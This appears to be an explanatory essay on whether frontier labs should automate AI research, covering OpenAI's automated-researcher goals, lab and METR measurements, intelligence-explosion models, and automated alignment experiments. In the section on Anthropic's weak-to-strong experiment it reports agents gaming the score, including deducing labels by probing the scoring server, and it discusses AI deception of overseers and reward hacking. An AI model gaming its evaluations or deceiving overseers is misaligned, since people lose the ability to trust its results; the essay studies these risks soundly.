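# Should frontier AI labs aim to automate AI research?

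## What does OpenAI mean to build by 2028, and how much AI research do models already do?

Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems. The work includes choosing what to try, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. Until about 2025, people did nearly all of this work at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs now give a large part of it to agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computer cluster.

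If agents did all AI research, each generation of models could design and build a more capable one, which would then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Some expect it to set off an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Whether the result would be acceptable to people depends heavily on alignment, getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and act on values they endorse.

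In 1965, before there was an AI industry, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The idea remained speculation for half a century because no program could do a notable share of AI research. In the late 2010s, Google researchers trained neural networks to design other neural networks, but only from options that people had drawn up. Then language models learned to code. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher, and two years later OpenAI's leaders gave dates for a machine that would do AI research in general.

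### The intern and the researcher

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said in an October 2025 livestream that they wanted to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern was meant to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, according to the news site AI Productivity. "We may totally fail at this goal," Altman wrote on X on the day of the livestream, but he said the possible impact was large enough that the public should know about the plan.

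OpenAI distinguishes an intern from a researcher mainly by how long the system can work without help. At the time of the livestream, Pachocki said existing models could handle tasks of up to about five hours. An intern should manage tasks that would take a person a few days. The 2028 system should carry out larger research projects mostly on its own, and Pachocki describes it as "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, adds that the researcher, unlike an intern, would set its own research questions.

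In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on September 6, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction is too much. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and announced the result. That is a fair complaint, though OpenAI also released enough numbers for outsiders to form their own view. OpenAI has been vaguer about 2028. The September post describes even the finished automated researcher as working "under human supervision".

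### What OpenAI measured

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. This figure, the most quoted from September, measures running time, so an agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds six hours to the total. Kahn's article misreported it as three days of "research output" per human day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the time of subagents that other agents launch.

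The post gives other figures on activity too. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown considerably over that period. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came.

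OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to pursue to communicating findings. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents' work had spread across most of the research process, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown markedly. High-level planning, which includes deciding what to research, was still a very small share.

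OpenAI used another AI agent to review researchers' sessions and classify whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Task difficulty was also estimated, as the time a person would have needed to do the task. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks included at least one human intervention.

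The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, emphasized tasks that agents finished without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks this way in October when the work would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. The rates varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

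That spread affects how to read the trend, because OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated between March and October. In an invented example where monitoring makes up a quarter of delegated tasks and serving code the rest, agents would succeed 38.5% of the time at the rates above. If monitoring rose to 60% of tasks, the overall rate would climb to about 57% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, which biases the trend upward. The bias can also run the other way, if growing trust leads people to delegate harder jobs. The Rundown AI likewise notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the doubling. Better models very likely contributed, given how much models improved on fixed tests over the same months, but the 23-point rise doesn't cleanly measure their contribution.

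OpenAI's researchers seem to value AI agents highly. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In interviews, though, researchers complained of "AI slop" and of agents' poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began releasing around the start of September. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their edge in ideas.

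### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and are a poor guide to quality.

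Its better evidence comes from tests with a fixed target. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The exact multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and a real training run is unlikely to become 52 times faster. But people and models faced the same task, and Mythos Preview's speed-up was far larger than the human one.

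Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which the human researcher had gone off on an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. On another 127 moments, at which the human's move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of progress between models. Because the human had chosen badly in all 129 cases, it is only weak evidence that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic does not present it that way.

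Anthropic proposed a more direct measure in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development AI leads. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings. The 26% is a share of all the work, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers had already chosen to delegate.

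Google DeepMind offered an early example of AI models speeding up their own training. In May 2025 it described AlphaEvolve, an agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to make one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall saving was small because that piece must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

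### What outsiders found

Developers' impressions of their own speed are no more reliable than company figures. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

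The slowdown found in METR's 2025 trial is out of date, because it came from early-2025 tools used on large projects that the developers knew better than any model could. METR started a new round later that year and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result clearly ruled out zero effect. Many developers did not want to work without AI, even for pay, and held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. METR concluded that its estimates were unreliable and that the true speed-up was probably larger. The 2025 trial also found that developers felt faster than they were, which is still a reason to discount surveys such as Anthropic's of March 2026. In that survey, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much. Anthropic also discounts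 this figure and cites METR's work as one of its reasons.

METR (2026) noted in July that most tests of AI research ability either lack a human baseline or have one only at 8 or 40 hours. The problems are also often simpler than frontier work, so an agent might do well on "textbook" problems and still be unable to improve an algorithm that experts have spent years refining. By November, some of the tests had become too easy for the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

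The closest thing to an outside audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

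This was not a controlled experiment, and readers cannot check most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, concludes more broadly that the existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of that evidence depends on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

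### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic reports smaller gains on measures that are closer to research progress. Code per engineer rose eightfold, while staff estimated their own output at four times what it would have been without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August 2026 risk report claimed a significant speed-up for research as a whole, but less than a doubling. METR's estimate a few months later was close to a doubling, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for risks from automated R&D.

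A rule from computing called Amdahl's law explains much of the shrinkage. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing code takes up 57% of the work of AI research and becomes eight times faster, the research as a whole goes only twice as fast. Even if coding became instantaneous, the research would go only about 2.3 times as fast, because the other 43% of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this problem. Once Claude was producing code in bulk, human review became the new bottleneck, so the company had Claude review code as well.

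Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years, but no one at Anthropic would have spent four years on it, so the fixes shouldn't be counted as four years of progress saved.

How much the remaining human work will slow progress is disputed. Anthropic argues that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight, and that researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which agents now do well. On this view, the judgment humans still provide is a small part of the job, and each person can apply it to far more experiments than before. OpenAI's September post is more guarded. It says that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hard to automate take up more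 of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks that matter.

Computing power is another limit, and better agents do not remove it. Testing an idea for a frontier model can tie up thousands of chips for days. Agents can prepare a hundred such experiments overnight, but the lab must still choose the few it has the chips to run.

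## Would automating AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

Amdahl's law describes a one-off gain in research speed. An intelligence explosion would need a loop in which each round of AI research takes less time than the last.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research nonprofit Forethought, explains the loop with a toy model. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power an AI researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling is harder because the easy ideas have already been found. If it takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months.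 Progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would, in theory, fit into the first eight months.

Forethought holds the chips fixed because software can improve faster. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, while a lab can use a better algorithm almost immediately.

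The AI workforce could be very large from the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has the chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about half a million tokens in a run of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the paper allows for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, but it might cost far more at first. Forethought considers a case where an AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so 10 million AIs do the work of a few thousand people.

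### The model

The authors of the Chan paper include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Eth and Davidson. They model the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software, including its algorithms, data and training methods, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of research labor by people or AIs. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

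Once AI does all the research, better software means more AI researchers on the same chips, or more capable ones. Chan and colleagues therefore assume that E grows in proportion to A. Putting that into the equation gives the growth rate of software quality, with c as a constant:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. As A rises, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

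The paper works through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months in total, software improves ten times as fast as it does now. Labs would then get as far in five weeks or so as they currently get in a year.

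The λ of 1.40 in this example looks too high. Economists normally cap λ at 1 because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way, whereas at 1.40, ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. If λ is lowered to 1 and r stays the same, the example reaches the same result in about 23 months instead of 17. But the example is cautious in starting from today's pace, which leaves out any jump when millions of AIs join a few thousand people. Forethought guesses that this jump could shorten the first doubling to a month or two.

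Even Forethought doesn't expect the acceleration to last long. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

### How well does anyone know r?

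Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Only the 90% interval for language models stays above 1 (1.07 to 3.21), while the other two extend down to 0.73 and 0.38. Forethought had relied on earlier Epoch figures, such as 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for computer chess, so the two groups are mostly arguing over estimates from the same source.

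Counting a field's papers misses a lot of the research it draws on. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research. Counting only the labs' own staff and chips would likewise leave out academic research.

A more serious problem is that all of these estimates come from years in which labs were also buying many more chips. Some software advances, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Crediting such gains to software makes an estimate too high for a world in which the number of chips is fixed, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They also list reasons why r could be higher than the estimates. For instance, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run,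 and one brilliant researcher may contribute more than any number of mediocre ones.

A correction in the appendix to Ho and Whitfill's post matters more than the wide intervals. They estimate from labs' spending that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and labor for the rest. If automation multiplies only the labor, and labor and computing power can partly substitute for each other, the r that matters for an explosion is a third of the original. One central estimate falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and all the others also fall below 1.

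### Can researchers make up for chips?

The correction assumes that labor can substitute for chips to a moderate degree. At one extreme, clever researchers could get by with fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. At the other, every promising idea would need a large experiment, and researchers would wait for chips no matter how many of them there were.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how readily AI labs substitute between researchers and computing power when their relative prices change. They used 27 data points on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes and an explosion is plausible. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the paper's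 model allows an explosion only if human researchers could have set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and labs bought far more of it per employee. That pattern gave a σ of 2.58, well within the range that would allow an explosion. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead of raw computing power. Because those runs had grown so much, the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages. With this measure, the same data gave a σ of −0.10. That is effectively zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

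The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Forethought responds to the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This argument holds if labs can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments must keep up with the frontier. The same algorithms also make the frontier run more efficient, so an experiment that has to keep up would need as much compute relative to that run as before. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, but small runs may be a poor guide to what works at increasingly large scales.

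Neither value of σ deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The ratio itself is in doubt, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The first estimate is also unreliable, because it fell sharply when Whitfill and Wu added the size of training runs to the calculation, which should not have changed it much.

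A bottleneck could also take effect too late to prevent an explosion. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which labor and chips are mild complements, with a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would then speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. At that speed, a year of progress would take under two weeks, which most people would call an explosion. If σ is close to zero, there would be almost no speed-up.

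Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of existing data won't settle the question. They propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers to see how much each group discovers, and testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Few organizations could do the second experiment properly, because it needs enough chips for a frontier training run.

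### Human tasks and slow training runs

The equation also assumes that AI does all of the research. By Amdahl's law, any work left to people would limit the speed-up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes efficiency gains, which give a lab more AI labor from the same chips, from capability gains, which shrink the set of tasks that only people can do. Only capability gains raise the limit. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the problem, but they have no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

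Training takes time as well. In the paper's example, the third doubling takes about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, while a frontier training run can last three months or more. To keep that pace, labs would have to get several doublings out of each run, shorten the runs, or keep improving a model after its main training. All three happen to some extent now, but nobody knows how far they can go.

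In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) focuses on this delay and calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If a trip always takes at least a week, then at most 52 fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Capabilities can still grow extremely fast, but they can't become infinite by a certain date, as they do in the standard equation when r is above 1. That would require the generation time to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet this condition, because they total less than two years however many there are, but trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their total grows without limit.

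Ord thinks the generation time probably has a floor. Progress would then accelerate until the loop reached that floor, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and eventually level off. That could still be dangerous, because even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would deliver a decade of progress every year. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later, so a reliable estimate of r above 1 would be evidence for an explosion but not proof.

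### Has it started?

Economists led by METR's Tom Cunningham study a more modest possibility, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

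They put the actual figure at about 9% per index point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, the estimated benefit to Anthropic's staff went from about nothing to the fourfold gain in the company's survey. Fourfold is very likely too high, which would make the true figure lower than 9%. But 9% is an average over the 16 points, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones.

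The 15% threshold also depends on r, which Cunningham and colleagues take to be about 1. The threshold drops to about 11% if r is 1.4, and to about 8% if r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. The 9% figure would already exceed that 8% threshold. The calculation helps show what labs should measure, but the six-point gap between 9% and 15% is too small to be reassuring when r is this uncertain.

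Any acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as speeding up code or proving theorems, and slowly at everything else. The economists consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

### Forecasts

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027. Josephson (2025) notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a takeoff this fast may depend on a software intelligence explosion. At the end of 2025, the forecasters behind the scenario released a new model. It put fully automated coding several years later than their earlier model, mostly because they now expected a smaller speed-up from AI before that point.

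Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. The horizon used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If that continues, AI systems will complete tasks of several months by mid-2028, which is long enough for many AI research projects. But METR's tasks stop at 16 hours, as Ord points out, and METR says the current version of its test can't measure longer horizons. Going from 16 hours to three months of full-time work takes five more doublings, which would take 15 months at the recent pace and almost three years at the older one.

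Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Someone who thinks r is below 1 could accept this forecast of automation and still expect no explosion. The closest thing to a forecast of the explosion itself is an August 2025 METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues report, on whether growth in effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave it 8%. Both groups answered before METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, and would probably give higher chances now.

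*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of frontier labs and nine academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample wasn't representative, since the team invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal connections and referrals. The interviewees mostly agreed that progress would run from coding assistants to agents that develop AI on their own, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than lab staff, who see unreleased models and know how their companies use them, but also work for companies that are betting on automation. Seventeen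 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and AI research for their own use, out of public view.

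## Can automated researchers solve alignment, and can people check their work?

OpenAI's first public plan to automate research, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", running it on vast amounts of computing power, and using it to align superintelligence step by step. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new team with Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. OpenAI gave itself four years, and Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

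Labs relied heavily on people rating a model's answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once models were much smarter than the people rating them. A human-level automated researcher looked like an easier target, because people would only have to align a system about as capable as themselves, which could then help align a better one. Leike also argued that checking research is easier than doing it, much as a reviewer can judge in hours a paper that took months to write. Where people struggled to judge the work, other AI models would help them, an approach known as scalable oversight. OpenAI also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its tests would detect them.

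The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen sources who said the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Tech Brew, summarizing a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team's end is poor evidence about whether the plan could work, since OpenAI never gave the team the promised resources.

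OpenAI has since returned to the idea. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment is part of the company's most urgent priority. Leike went to Anthropic and co-wrote one of the first real tests of automated alignment research.

### The objection from Yudkowsky and MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI risk organization he co-founded, think the plan to have AI solve alignment is circular. To work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI would need a deep understanding of minds, including how they deceive. An AI with that understanding could also deceive its overseers, so people would have to align it before they could trust its answer. Yudkowsky and MIRI also don't expect people to be able to check the answer, because alignment experts can't agree on which human proposals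 are any good. Training an AI to write proposals that experts like would make them persuasive, but they could still be wrong.

Leike replies that the first automated researcher can be much more modest. It needs to be about as good as human experts at alignment research and safe enough to use, which Leike calls a minimum viable product for alignment. It wouldn't have to solve the problem for superintelligence in one step. Much of its output would be code and experiments that people can inspect, and it could lack many of the abilities needed for a takeover.

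In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that any AI able to take control from people could probably also do expert-level alignment research. If so, someone would probably have an AI that could do this research for at least a while before people lost control. But a fast intelligence explosion could make that period very short, and the argument doesn't address MIRI's doubt that experts would recognize a wrong solution.

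### Nine agents and a single score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model stands in for people, and a stronger one for a future AI smarter than they are. The weak model labels training examples, with plenty of mistakes, and the strong model learns from the labels. If the strong model only copies the weak one, it ends up no better. Researchers want it to do better by using what it learned in earlier training.

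They measure success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after it has learned from the weak one. The best possible score is what the strong model would get if it learned from correct labels instead. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

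The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and the student four billion, both tiny by frontier standards. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then had five days, and they reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They could run code, share findings on a forum and send attempts to a server that returned the score. Each agent got a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start. Without the different starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and scored lower, at almost three times the human score.

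Part of the difference between 0.97 and 0.23 comes from effort. The agents put in about seven times as many hours as the two people, assuming the people worked eight-hour days. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in their technical report on the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that this let the agents tune their methods to the test.

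Results on other tasks are a better guide to how useful the methods are. With some retuning, the best method scored 0.94 at judging math answers and 0.47 at judging code, about double the human baseline on code. Another method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, and gained half a point, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 already knew, so the result doesn't rule out success with a better setup.

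The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents deduced correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers detected and disqualified these attempts but had not predicted them.

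Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves. This supports Leike's claim about checking, at least for a problem where it was already clear from a score which ideas were worth reading.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) studied ten kinds of misbehavior that labs want to remove from their products, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's false belief. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small model. An agent had to write up each method before seeing any results, and another Claude checked the code for rule-breaking. The method then got about 30 minutes of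 training on one GPU. Methods could not train the small model to copy Claude or any other stronger model, and those that clearly damaged its general abilities did not count.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one, averaged across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. Because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, a method that achieves nothing on one benchmark gets zero overall. According to Anthropic, the best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

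Each failure had one benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, they reduced the misbehavior in audits by Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. These results are much stronger than Anthropic's in April, when one of the two methods it tried on new tasks failed on code.

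For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and choosing the agents' winner from roughly 150 attempts favors lucky scores. The averages also exaggerate the difference. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, yet Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, and they don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

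Another part of the study is closer to the Superalignment plan because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was only two points behind Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it was optimizing directly for the audit that measured its success. The result also covers only those ten failures, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a real frontier model might get.

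### Research that no score can settle

Carlsmith groups research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, where Carlsmith includes mathematics, they also have to interpret experiments or check proofs, but evidence and logic settle many disputes. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, as in philosophy.

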